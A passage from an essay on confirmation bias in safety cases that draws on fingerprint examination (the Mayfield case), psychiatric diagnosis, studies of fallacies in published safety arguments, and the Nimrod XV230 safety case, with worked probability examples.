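Only one experiment dealt with safety cases themselves. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) of BlackBerry QNX tested whether the notation people use to write a safety argument influences its structure. He presented the paper at the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium in Brighton in 2016. The abstract does not give the result, the number of participants or the notations he compared. Hobbs claims there that researchers have shown it to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. The experiments with testers don't support a claim that strong, because none of them involved a safety case.

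Three years later, in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, Hobbs (2019) summarised his finding as "some evidence" that using GSN leads to confirmation bias. His explanation is much the same as Leveson's, that whoever writes the case sets out to argue that the system is safe.

Some features of GSN could encourage confirmation bias. Hobbs points out that an author can colour a claim yellow to show that there is counter-evidence, but GSN offers no way to work out how the counter-evidence affects the rest of the argument. GSN also has no way to show that an author relies mainly on one piece of evidence and treats two others as back-up. Suppose a company claims that its programmers are competent because they all attended a training course. The attendance records may be accurate, but the teacher was new and the course was two years old and mostly about a different programming language.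 GSN can still make the records look like solid support for the claim.

For years, QNX had also written its arguments as Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that assign a probability to each claim and calculate how doubt about one affects the others. The author has to state how much she trusts the training records, and can see how the probability of the top claim changes if she trusts them less. Like a GSN diagram, though, the network would not reveal a hazard the author had left out.

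Hobbs's explanation concerns the instruction to argue for safety, which an author could follow in any notation, including prose. QNX later kept GSN but asked its engineers to look for reasons why the system was unsafe. An experimenter would have to vary the notation and the instruction independently to separate their effects. Showing that notation changes an argument's structure would not be enough, because two arguments with different structures can overlook the same hazard.

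### From a short task to a safety team

Building a safety case differs from solving a 15-minute puzzle in ways that could make bias either stronger or weaker. A safety team works for months, and unexpected test results, disagreements among colleagues and questions from an independent assessor give it more chances to notice a mistake than Wason's students had. But the team also has a deadline and an employer who wants approval, and may have spent years on the design. Students solving puzzles had no such reason to want a particular answer, so the experiments provide very little evidence about motivated reasoning.

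Performance also depends on the task. The company staff in Calikli and Bener's study did far better on the everyday card questions than on the abstract ones. An engineer who fails a puzzle about letters and numbers may do much better on one about brakes and valves, because she knows how they can fail. The puzzle results are therefore better evidence that engineers can search in a biased way than of how often they do so at work.

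In a direct test, experimenters would give teams of safety engineers the same system and documents, with several serious flaws planted in them. They would tell half the teams to argue that the system was safe and the other half that it was dangerous. Each team would keep a private list of every doubt that came up. If the teams arguing for safety listed fewer of the planted flaws, their goal would have narrowed their search, as Leveson predicts. If they listed just as many but left them out of the finished argument, the problem would be in what they chose to report.

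Such an experiment would not need to be enormous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten planted flaws, that the two kinds of team differ by two flaws on average, and that the standard deviation among teams with the same instruction is also two. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of teams needed for each instruction is roughly

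n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² / 2² ≈ 16

Thirty-two teams of three make 96 engineers. If the real difference were only one flaw, the experiment would need about 63 teams for each of the two instructions, or 378 engineers in total, and few companies would lend that many.

A team could also find more flaws and still misjudge the system. For example, a team told to argue that the system is dangerous might make a harmless oddity sound alarming. The experimenters could check for this by gisome teams a version with the flaws repaired, then asking independent reviewers to decide from each team's document whether the system was safe enough to use. The better instruction would lead reviewers to reject the flawed version and accept the repaired one.

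To answer Ladkin's objection about prescriptive regimes, the experimenters would also need a third set of teams to carry out a fixed list of analyses and tests and report every result without arguing for any conclusion.

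## Expert judgment in forensic science and medicine

Like safety reviewers, fingerprint examiners and doctors judge evidence for a living and often know which answer somebody hopes for. This makes them a closer comparison than students solving number puzzles. Researchers can also check an examiner's conclusion if they know who left the print.

Expertise makes people good at comparing prints. In an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Dusting for Fingerprints*, experts correctly matched just over 92% of the prints that belonged to a supposed criminal and wrongly matched only 0.68% of very similar prints from innocent people. *The Nature of Expertise in Fingerprint Examiners* (2010), a summary of earlier research, concludes that experience appears to improve accuracy. But skilled examiners can still be open to suggestion.

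### The Mayfield fingerprint

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and asked for help identifying it. An FBI computer search produced 20 candidates, and an examiner named Green decided the print came from one of them, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner verified the match, and a unit chief agreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. Two weeks later, the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud, and the FBI withdrew its identification.

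The US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General investigated the mistake and found that the two men's fingerprints were unusually alike. Examiners compare the points where a ridge ends or splits in two, and as many as ten of these points formed a similar pattern on both men's fingers. A computer search makes such a coincidence much easier to find. Suppose, hypothetically, that one finger in 100 million resembles the Madrid print this closely. A detective who checks one suspect's ten fingers will almost never find one, but the FBI's 470 million stored prints would include about five.

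After Green noticed the resemblance, he began to interpret unclear parts of the Madrid print to fit Mayfield's. The investigators could show this because he had marked seven points for the computer before he saw Mayfield's print. Afterwards he changed three of them from splits to endings and one from an ending to a split, and moved another over by one ridge. All five changes made the Madrid print look more like Mayfield's. Daoud's print later showed that four of the five original markings had been correct. Green also marked five more points that did not exist on Daoud's finger, which brought his total from 10 to 15.

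The examiners also relied on tiny details such as pores and dots. The unit chief found one pair of dots very persuasive, although it appeared on only one of Mayfield's recorded prints and was missing from another he gave the same day. The examiners counted small details that agreed with a match and dismissed those that didn't. The investigators contrasted this with Interpol's advice on "fair reasoning", that an area too blurred to count as a difference is also too blurred to count as a similarity.

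Larger differences needed an explanation, because under the FBI's rules a single unexplained difference rules out a match. Nothing in the upper left part of the Madrid print matched Mayfield's finger. The examiners decided this part came from a separate touch, possibly by another finger or another person. But the ridges flowed consistently across the gap and the pressure looked the same on both sides, so two separate touches would have had to line up by an extraordinary coincidence. Green attributed some differences in the distances between points to the finger slipping or twisting.

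The Office of the Inspector General considered the examiners' explanations for the smaller differences individually plausible, but thought there were too many of them. It listed 15 differences. If each explanation had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 15 were right would be 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%. In practice the explanations would not be fully independent, because one slip of the finger could account for several differences. But an examiner who considers them one at a time may not notice how much doubt has built up. A safety engineer could make the same mistake with a series of odd test results.

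The FBI had two later chances to catch its error. On 13 April the Spanish police reported that Mayfield's prints did not match. Two days later, before finding out why the Spanish police disagreed, the FBI examiners repeated that they were "absolutely confident". They had not known that Mayfield was a Muslim when they first made the identification, but they knew by the time they repeated it. One of them admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical of the match if the suspect had had a different background.

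The court appointed its own expert, Kenneth Moses, which gave a second chance to catch the error, and he also matched the print to Mayfield. Moses was independent of the FBI and worked for the court rather than for a side he might favour, but he knew what the FBI had concluded. He later described his mind shifting "toward agreement with the Bureau's identification" as he found similarities. The investigators recommended new procedures for blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know the first one's conclusion.

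### Experts who judged their own cases again

We can't tell from one notorious error how often examiners are biased. Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist, wanted to know whether examiners would change their minds about an old case if they saw it in a new context. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*, Dave Charlton, who supervised a British police fingerprint laboratory, was certain they would not and urged Dror not to waste his time.

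Dror, Charlton and Péron (2005), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, covertly tested five fingerprint experts. Each expert received prints they had matched about five years earlier, but was led to think the prints came from the Mayfield case. The Psychologist reported that only one expert still called the prints a match, three said they did not match, and one could not decide.

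It is startling that four of the five examiners changed their judgments, but telling them that the match was a famous mistake gave them a very strong hint. The experiment also had no comparison group that re-examined their old prints without any background story, so it can't show how often examiners change their minds anyway. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) noted that examiners who receive the same prints twice sometimes contradict themselves.

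Dror and Charlton then tested six experts with information closer to what they might hear in ordinary work, such as that the suspect had confessed. The experts had previously judged half of the prints to be matches and half to be exclusions. They judged some of the prints again without any added information, as a control. They changed their earlier answer in six of 48 judgments, and these changes came from four of the six experts. Changes were most common when the prints were difficult and when the expert had received extra information. This suggests a much smaller effect than the first experiment did, but six changes are too few to measure it well.

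In both experiments, the information sometimes led experts to depart from their own earlier conclusions. They did not know they had seen the prints before, so they were not defending their own opinions. Their position was closer to that of someone reviewing a safety argument than someone writing one, because a reviewer also receives the conclusion from somebody else.

### Reviews of the research and examiners' objections

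In *Cognitive bias research in forensic science*, Cooper and Meterko (2019) reviewed 29 studies, 11 of them on fingerprints. They found evidence of confirmation bias from information about the suspect or the crime in nine studies, from how examiners used comparison samples in four, and from knowing an earlier conclusion in four. Most of the studies tested working examiners or trainees. Both authors work for the Innocence Project, which tries to free wrongly convicted people. The organization concluded from their review that even well-trained and experienced forensic scientists may be susceptible. The fingerprint evidence is fairly broad, but each of the 13 other fields had only one to three studies.

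Many of the objections come from forensic examiners themselves. Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues (*Cognitive Bias and Blindness*, 2017) surveyed examiners around the world because some appeared to think blind testing unnecessary. Several fingerprint examiners told the Mayfield investigators that their method had an error rate of zero, or nearly zero, when properly applied. Critics reply that the examiner's judgment is part of the method, so nobody can measure the method's errors separately from the examiner's.

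*Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, a more recent review, raises the better objection that methodological flaws and unrealistic conditions limit how far the research applies to real casework. Dror's first experiment partly avoids this problem because the experts did not know they were in a study and could use their usual facilities. However, the experiment was tiny, and the story they were told was far from routine.

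The same review points out that irrelevant information does not always lead to error. A suspect who has confessed is usually more likely to be guilty, so an examiner who takes the confession into account may be right more often. The error arises when someone else counts the confession again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the confession multiplies the odds of guilt by 10 and the fingerprint alone multiplies them by 20. Together they should multiply the odds by 200. If the examiner has already included the confession in her judgment of the print, she will report a factor of 200, and a court that then adds the confession will multiply the odds by 2,000.

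### Recording a judgment before seeing the suspect

Linear sequential unmasking is a procedure meant to stop forensic examiners from reasoning backwards from a suspect's sample to the trace found at the crime scene. An examiner studies the trace and records its features and how clear they are before she sees the suspect's sample. She can revise her first reading afterward, but she has to record what she changed, so that a reviewer can see which features she found before the comparison. The laboratory also withholds other information until she needs it.

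*Cognitive issues in fingerprint analysis* (2011), another study by Dror's group, supports the reasoning behind this procedure. It found that experts analysed a crime-scene mark differently when a comparison print was present. The Mayfield case also supports it, since Green's first reading was more accurate than his revised one. Cooper and Meterko also recommend controlling the order in which examiners receive information. This evidence suggests that the comparison print influences examiners, but it doesn't show that laboratories using the procedure make fewer mistakes. Showing that would require a trial in which examiners worked on prints of known origin with and without the procedure.

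The procedure would also have limits. Green had marked seven points before he saw Mayfield's print, but he told investigators that he ignored such markings when comparing prints. A record would have helped only if somebody had made him explain the changes. He would still have found the ten real similarities, and could still have attributed the upper left part to a second touch. Revising a first reading is also sometimes right, because a clear print can help an examiner make sense of a smudged one.

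### Psychiatrists and a wrong first diagnosis

Fingerprint examiners mostly interpret evidence they are given, whereas doctors also decide what evidence to ask for. Mendel, Traut-Mattausch and colleagues (2011), in *Confirmation bias: why psychiatrists stick to wrong preliminary diagnoses*, gave 75 psychiatrists and 75 medical students a description of a 65-year-old man who was often sad and close to tears and had apparently taken an overdose of sleeping pills. Participants had to choose between severe depression and Alzheimer's disease. The correct answer was Alzheimer's, but the researchers had written the description to suggest depression, and 97% of the psychiatrists chose depression.

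The participants then saw 12 short summaries of further information, six favouring each diagnosis. They could ask for the details behind as many as they liked, one at a time, before giving a final diagnosis. The summaries were evenly balanced, but the details pointed strongly to Alzheimer's. The psychiatrists' results were as follows:

| What the psychiatrist asked for | Psychiatrists | Wrong final diagnosis |
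|---|---|---|
| More items supporting the first diagnosis | 10 (13%) | 70% |
| Equal numbers for and against | 32 (43%) | 47% |
| More items against the first diagnosis | 33 (44%) | 27% |

The ten psychiatrists who searched one-sidedly were wrong most often, but they were a small group. The percentages correspond to 7, 15 and 9 wrong diagnoses, so 24 of the 31 mistakes came from psychiatrists who had asked for at least as much evidence against their first diagnosis as for it. If the ten had been wrong only as often as the balanced searchers, there would have been about two fewer mistakes. Some of the other psychiatrists may have interpreted the contrary evidence in a biased way, or misjudged it for other reasons.

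The psychiatrists also chose how to search. Those most convinced that the man was depressed may have asked for less contrary evidence and given it less weight. The researchers had made sure that nearly everyone's first diagnosis was wrong, which favored people who looked for reasons to change it. Mendel and colleagues acknowledge that the same approach could lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis, and they recommend a balanced search.

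Experience seems to have made psychiatrists less likely to search one-sidedly, but not more likely to reach the right diagnosis. Less experienced psychiatrists searched one-sidedly more often, with a correlation of −0.30 between experience and one-sided searching. Among the students, 25% searched one-sidedly, although the overall difference in searching between students and psychiatrists was not statistically significant. Yet 41% of the psychiatrists reached the wrong diagnosis, compared with 36% of the students.

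### What applies to reviewing a safety argument

A safety reviewer usually reads the author's argument before forming her own view of the system, much as Green reread the Madrid print with Mayfield's beside it. She could instead study the kettle first and write down the hazards she can think of and the test results she would expect from a safe kettle. If the author's hazard log then listed only shock and fire, she would be more likely to notice that it left out the lid falling off. She would have to keep her original list and explain anything she later crossed out.

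The Mayfield case also suggests that adding reviewers helps less if each knows what the others decided. If each of four reviewers has a 20% chance of missing a flaw and they judge independently, the chance that all four miss it is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If the last three follow the first, it remains 20%. Ferrell's defence of aviation certification relied on several people reviewing the same data, and the protection this gives depends partly on whether they form their opinions separately.

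Other parts of the forensic remedy are harder to apply to safety arguments. A laboratory can hide the suspect's print until the examiner has studied the trace, but a safety reviewer will always know that the author thinks the system is safe. Deciding which information is irrelevant is also harder. A fingerprint examiner doesn't need to hear about a confession, because it isn't evidence about the ridges in the print, but accidents with an earlier model of kettle may be very good evidence about the new one.

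The error rates do not transfer to safety reviews either. The FBI learned of its mistake because the Spanish police found Daoud, but an unsafe system can run for years without an accident, and its reviewers may never learn that they were wrong. The psychiatrists in Mendel's study were given the correct diagnosis as one of two options, with six summaries that supported it, whereas a reviewer looking for a hazard that the author missed has to think of it herself.

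## Flaws found by reading real safety arguments, and what practitioners say

If safety case authors are biased, the documents they write should show some sign of it. A few researchers have read real safety arguments to look for mistakes and found many. It is harder to tell which mistakes came from bias, because a reader sees only what the author chose to include.

### Three public safety arguments

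Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, suspected that fallacies were common in safety arguments. They found eight publicly available arguments, in fields from commuter rail to nuclear engineering, and chose three that non-experts could follow. The first supported a plan by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, to let aircraft fly with less vertical distance between them. The second came from a preliminary study of how Eurocontrol might argue that its whole airspace was safe. The third concerned a proposed store for radioactive waste in Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in Switzerland, and its authors expected the clay to stay stable enough for at least ten million years.

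Two of the researchers separately read each argument, marked any reasoning they thought was faulty, and then agreed on a final list. They judged only the reasoning, not whether the airspace or the waste store was safe.

| Fallacy | Vertical separation | Waste store | Whole airspace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons that do not bear on the claim | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Ambiguous or misleading language | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
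| Distracting material (red herring) | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Omission of key evidence | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| General claim based on too little evidence | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Wrong conclusion from the reasons given | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Assuming the whole is safe because the parts are | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 29 | 2 | 14 | 45 |

The most common fallacy, with 16 instances, was giving reasons that have nothing to do with the claim. For example, the vertical separation argument includes four reasons to believe that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Three of them are only that somebody had specified various parts of the training, but a complete specification can still describe bad training. The total of 16 exaggerates the problem, because 15 of the instances involved one inference repeated in that argument. Counting it once would reduce the overall total from 45 to 31.

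Both reviewers found the argument for the waste store the most convincing, but they still found gaps in it. A panel of experts had chosen which scenarios to analyse, and the argument omitted the scenarios the panel had rejected and its reasons for rejecting them. It also contained no evidence for the claim that uncertainties had been treated pessimistically.

Their separate tallies imply that the reviewers' findings overlapped on only eight of the 45 fallacies and none of the five omissions. The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many fallacies neither noticed. In the whole-airspace argument, one reviewer found ten fallacies and the other found eight, including four (40%) of the first reviewer's ten. If the second reviewer caught 40% of all the fallacies, there were 8 / 0.4 = 20 altogether, six of which neither reviewer noticed. This assumes that they searched independently and that all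 fallacies are equally easy to see. If some are harder to see, the reviewers probably missed more than six.

Greenwell and colleagues then combined their findings with five general lists of fallacies, mostly by philosophers, into a list of 33 fallacies for safety arguments. They divided these into eight classes: circular reasoning, diversionary arguments, fallacious appeals (such as to an irrelevant authority), mathematical fallacies, unsupported assertions, anecdotal arguments, omission of key evidence, and linguistic fallacies. They devised these classes after reading the three arguments and did not recount the fallacies using them, so the table uses their earlier names.

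### Three fallacies in a kettle's safety case

An author omits key evidence when an otherwise complete argument lacks evidence it needs. Suppose the kettle's safety case contains this argument: "The cut-out works whenever the kettle boils dry, because it worked in all 200 trials." If all 200 trials used new kettles, the author has left out evidence about old ones full of limescale. Trials of old kettles might repair or refute the argument.

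Another author might write, "The jug and the electrical base have each passed their tests, so the kettle is safe." Greenwell and colleagues call this fallacious composition, because the author has not considered how the parts affect one another. Water could run down the outside of the jug after pouring and reach the contacts when the user puts the jug back on its base. The whole-airspace study contains the same fallacy. It argues that the airspace is safe because each region is, but does not consider what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to a colleague in the next region.

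The third example is arguing from ignorance: "Nobody has found evidence of any hazard besides shock and fire, so the hazard log is complete." Greenwell and colleagues would accept this if the author described a sufficiently thorough search for other hazards that had found none. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the log lacks a serious hazard. If nobody has looked, the chance is still 30%. A search that would find such a hazard 80% of the time, but finds nothing, reduces the chance to

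0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%

A half-hearted search that would find it only 10% of the time reduces the chance to about 28%. All three authors could truthfully write that they knew of no other hazards.

### Which flaws favour safety

Carelessness could explain many of the 45 fallacies. An author who lists irrelevant reasons may have good ones elsewhere, and an ambiguous sentence may just be bad writing. In the eleven fallacies most likely to make a system look safer than the evidence warrants, the author claims more than the evidence covers. These are the five omissions, the four general claims based on too little evidence, and the two cases of fallacious composition.

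Even these eleven don't necessarily show bias. Whoever wrote the kettle argument, for example, may have tested old kettles successfully and forgotten to include the results, and only someone with access to the company's records could tell.

The fact that the mistakes all support a claim of safety is also weak evidence of confirmation bias. Safety arguments consist almost entirely of such claims, so a careless author's mistakes would support them too. Numerical estimates would provide a better test because they can be wrong in either direction. A researcher could compare predicted failure rates with those observed in service. Unbiased authors should be too optimistic no more than about half the time, and less often if they deliberately chose cautious figures. If optimistic and pessimistic errors were equally likely, 15 or more of 20 independent estimates would be too optimistic only about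 2% of the time.

Greenwell and colleagues were not studying bias, and some of their choices made it harder to see. They assumed that safety arguments contain no deliberate deception, so they left deceptive fallacies off their list. They also left out wishful thinking, because an author is very unlikely to argue openly that a system is safe because she wants it to be. This is sensible for classifying written arguments, but an author's wishes can still affect which tests she runs and which results she believes, even if no sentence in her argument is recognizably wishful.

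Greenwell and colleagues did include the fallacy of ignoring available counter-evidence, which means making a claim without addressing evidence that refutes it. It does not appear in their tallies, but reviewers who read only the argument usually could not detect it. They left out some fallacies that people commit when answering objections because, they said, refutations seldom appear in safety cases. This may be more revealing, because if they are right, people who write safety cases seldom discuss objections at all, as Leveson would expect. However, they mention this only in passing and do not say how often they looked for refutations and found none.

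### Recorded doubts about drones and other systems

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, collected defeaters, which are stated reasons to doubt some part of a safety argument. They searched for papers published between 2004 and 2024 and added arguments that they had written themselves about small drones. This gave them six safety arguments from ten papers, from which they derived seven broad categories:

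| Category | Example of a doubt about a drone |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | The battery has never had a fault, so the author assumes it is healthy |
| Context of use | The wind is stronger than expected and drains the battery |
| Validity of the evidence | The tests used to set a maximum wind speed did not include turbulent wind |
| Requirements | Nobody required the diagnostics to check the communications system |
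| Structure of the system | The transmitter fails and there is no backup |
| Adversaries | Somebody jams the radio signal |
| Uncertainty | Random turbulence stops the drone from avoiding an obstacle |

Nearly everything on Greenwell and colleagues' list would fit in the first row. Most of the other categories concern things that could go wrong with the drone or its surroundings. An author could overlook these through inexperience alone, for example if she had never flown a drone in strong wind. The missing turbulence tests have more to do with bias, since somebody chose which winds to test.

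Like Greenwell and colleagues, Gohar and colleagues list ignored counter-evidence as a fallacy. They illustrate it with an author who argues that a drone is safe because it has passed all the standard tests, without considering possible failures in real conditions. The illustration does not show how often authors ignore counter-evidence.

Their sample is also a poor guide to how common bias is. They often found papers with part of a safety argument but no defeaters, and left these out. This made sense for a catalogue of doubts, but it meant that somebody had already looked for doubts in every argument they studied. Leveson's criticism applies most strongly to arguments in which nobody has looked for doubts.

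### What practitioners say

Practitioners can describe how people write safety cases as well as what ends up in them. For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues invited 45 people to be interviewed, and nine agreed. They were two software developers, two safety analysts, a research engineer, two assessors from an American certification agency and two university researchers. Each had six to 25 years of experience. After the interviews, the researchers asked the nine to rate the benefits and difficulties they had mentioned from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important).

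The practitioners rated assurance cases highest for helping people communicate about safety and for helping developers think about it rigorously, with an average of 3.86 for each. (The averages suggest that only seven of the nine returned their ratings.) One safety analyst said that documenting the argument made him notice his assumptions and ask whether he had evidence for them. This is the opposite of what Leveson predicts, and much like what Rae hoped would happen when engineers write out their reasons.

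One of the assessors praised assurance cases as a way for manufacturers to present their design work to somebody who knows nothing about it, "trying to convince them that it's safe and effective". His description supports Leveson's side, because this is the situation Leveson worries about.

Confirmation bias came up under a difficulty that the researchers called "too flexible". Some participants thought it dangerous for manufacturers to construct their own arguments, because they might overlook or omit something. Cheng and colleagues interpreted this as a concern about confirmation bias, conflicts of interest or both. The difficulty ranked sixth of seven, although participants rated all seven as at least moderately important. The top-ranked difficulty was navigating very large assurance cases. Bias could still do as much harm as the higher-ranked difficulties, because people may never notice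 their own bias, whereas anyone who works with a huge diagram will notice that it is hard to read.

Seven participants recommended involving a wider range of people in the safety analysis, including outside reviewers. Practitioners also rely on other people to judge how far to trust a finished case. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* and found that the most common methods were peer review, defeaters and checklists. A colleague who looks for defeaters may find counter-evidence that an author missed. But the interviews concerned which methods people use, and a reviewer can use all three and still miss a serious flaw.

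For NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017), in *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"*, produced the study that Habli and colleagues treat as the main one on whether safety cases work. In Habli and colleagues' summary, it contains seven claims about assurance cases:

- They succeed where they are suitable.
- They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone.
- They allocate responsibility better than earlier practices did.
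- They organise information more effectively.
- They deal with modern problems of certification.
- They are an efficient route to certification.
- They are a practical and robust way to establish due diligence.

None of these claims is about whether authors look fairly for signs of danger. A company could organise its information well, allocate responsibility clearly and get certified quickly with a safety case that left out the worst hazard. The claim that assurance cases are more comprehensive is the most relevant, and researchers could test it by counting the hazards that engineers find with and without an assurance case. Habli and colleagues consider all seven claims too broad to study easily.

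Interviews can reveal that practitioners worry about bias or have seen it in others, but they are a poor way to find out how biased the interviewees are. An engineer who has unwittingly given too little weight to a failed test will honestly report that she considered it fairly. The software testers in Enoiu and colleagues' study, for instance, saw bias in testing more readily than in themselves. People who volunteer for interviews may also be unusual. Cheng and colleagues recruited from personal contacts and people who attended safety conferences, who probably take more interest in safety arguments than the average engineer.

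### The shortage of public safety cases

Few researchers get to read the safety cases that companies use. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study said that people seldom share real examples because the work is so sensitive, and that this lack of sharing also makes it harder for engineers to learn how to write safety cases. Habli and colleagues count the shortage of examples among the main obstacles to finding out whether safety cases work, and Gohar and colleagues blame it for their small sample. An earlier NASA report by Rinehart and Knight, *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation*, collected twelve examples of how people had used assurance cases, but they came from a wide range of industries.

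The available documents may be better or worse than typical safety cases. An organisation that publishes its safety case expects outsiders to examine it and may take more care. But some safety cases become public because of an accident, as the Nimrod aircraft's did, and these may be unusually bad. Both of the Eurocontrol arguments were preliminary, so some of their mistakes might have been corrected before anyone relied on them.

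Greenwell and colleagues found fallacies in all three safety arguments they read, and concluded that fallacies are prevalent in such arguments. Even if they had chosen the three at random, this would be weak evidence. If only 37% of safety arguments contained a fallacy, three random ones would all contain one about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). They also read just 33 pages in total, because they looked only at the main diagrams in the two Eurocontrol documents. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. An unfavorable test result could easily appear in one of those documents but be left out of the argument.

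People who work with companies see more. In *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (2019), Kane, Black and Koopman collected lessons from good and bad arguments they had come across, mostly for self-driving vehicles. Accounts like this help readers learn what mistakes to look for, but readers can't examine the original arguments or tell what proportion were bad.

A regulator could help by letting researchers read a random sample of its files in confidence and publish only the totals. To estimate the percentage of safety cases with a serious omission to within ten points, they would need up to about 96 of them:

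n ≈ 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96

They would also need the developers' test results and internal correspondence, since an omission is hard to recognise without knowing what the author could have included.

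## The Nimrod safety case and other cases written after the design

Accident investigators often see internal records that other readers of a safety case don't. The best-known safety case they have examined was for the Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft. Engineers started writing it after the aircraft had been flying for more than thirty years. The investigators studied how people wrote and approved the safety case, as well as its contents, so we can ask at each step whether bias, haste or money best explains the mistakes.

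### The fire and the inquiry

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire in flight over Helmand, Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who had reviewed the accident for the government, said in a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that it was the biggest loss of British service personnel in one incident since the Falklands War. Enemy forces cut short the examination of the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. A military Board of Inquiry still concluded that fuel had probably collected in a compartment by one of the tanks and ignited on a hot-air duct.

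According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the government asked Haddon-Cave, then a London barrister, to examine both the Nimrod's safety case and how organisations compile safety cases in general. He published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In its executive summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he wrote that three design flaws had played a crucial part. Engineers introduced these flaws when they installed the duct in about 1969, added an air-conditioning system that used it in about 1979, and fitted permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. He thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling.

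Quite possibly, nothing on the aircraft had broken. Britain's military air regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, explains in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* that a valve could have released surplus fuel as its designers intended. The fuel could then have run back along the outside of the aircraft and seeped in near the hot duct. Similarly, a kettle can boil dry with its lid open even though no part of it has broken.

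The defence company BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the safety case from 2001, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team finished it in 2005. QinetiQ, another defence company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk in time to prevent the accident. He called the Nimrod case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems responded that nobody would ever finally determine the cause of the accident, in a statement quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre in *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

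### Thirty years of flying as evidence

Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people working on the safety case believed they were writing down something they already knew.

A long service record is real evidence of safety, particularly against failures that happen often, but it is much weaker evidence about rare ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet has flown 400,000 hours without a certain kind of fire. If such fires really happened once in every 133,000 hours, the chance of getting this far without one would be

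e^(−400,000 / 133,000) ≈ 5%

The record therefore makes a much higher rate unlikely, but it doesn't rule out this one with much confidence. At this rate, a fleet flying 10,000 hours a year would have about a 7% chance of a fire each year.

The Nimrod's record was also less reassuring than 30 years of success suggests. By 2005, the fleet had flown for only about 16 years with the permanent refuelling equipment. The Military Aviation Authority mentions several earlier accidents, including one in which a crew ditched after a fire that nobody could put out. In November 2004, while work on the safety case continued, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

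Believing that an aircraft is safe can lead engineers to search for danger in a biased way, but it can also lead them to stop searching. Haddon-Cave's description of a "tickbox" exercise suggests that the Nimrod engineers hardly searched. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* better supports Leveson's explanation. According to its account of the Review, the task was to show from historical documents that the aircraft was safe, not to look for gaps in its safety. Engineers with that task had little reason to ask how the changes of 1979 and 1989 might combine.

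### Hazard H73

The engineers did notice that the duct was dangerous, and they listed it as hazard H73. But BAE Systems never assessed it properly. The safety case also contained several claims that made a fire seem less likely or less serious than it was, which the Military Aviation Authority compares with the real aircraft:

| Claim in the safety case | The aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither |
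| Crews used the duct only to start the engines | It was routinely in use throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing from some parts |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and by 2006 operational aircraft had a leak every fortnight |

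Mistakes like these can greatly change an estimate of risk. Suppose the duct really had been hot for only 1% of each flight, and a suppression system would have put out nine fires in ten. An uncontrolled fire would then be 100 × 10 = 1,000 times less likely than if the duct were always hot and there were no suppression system.

All four mistakes made the Nimrod seem safer, which is suspicious because a careless author could overlook a fire extinguisher as easily as assume one that wasn't there. But the investigators were trying to explain a fire, so they had less reason to report mistakes that made the aircraft seem more dangerous than it was. The mistakes may also have come from knowing too little about how crews used the aircraft. Operators at RAF Kinloss did not know that the safety case existed, and the Military Aviation Authority believes they would have caught the mistake about the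 duct.

Ignorance is a poorer excuse for the estimate of fuel leaks, because the people who made it claimed to have used "in-service data". Experience had also shown that the valve could release fuel during refuelling and that this fuel could get back inside the aircraft, but the safety case omitted this danger. People treated the aircraft's years of service as proof of safety without checking what had happened in them. That could be confirmation bias, or they may not have bothered to look.

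### Signing off unfinished work

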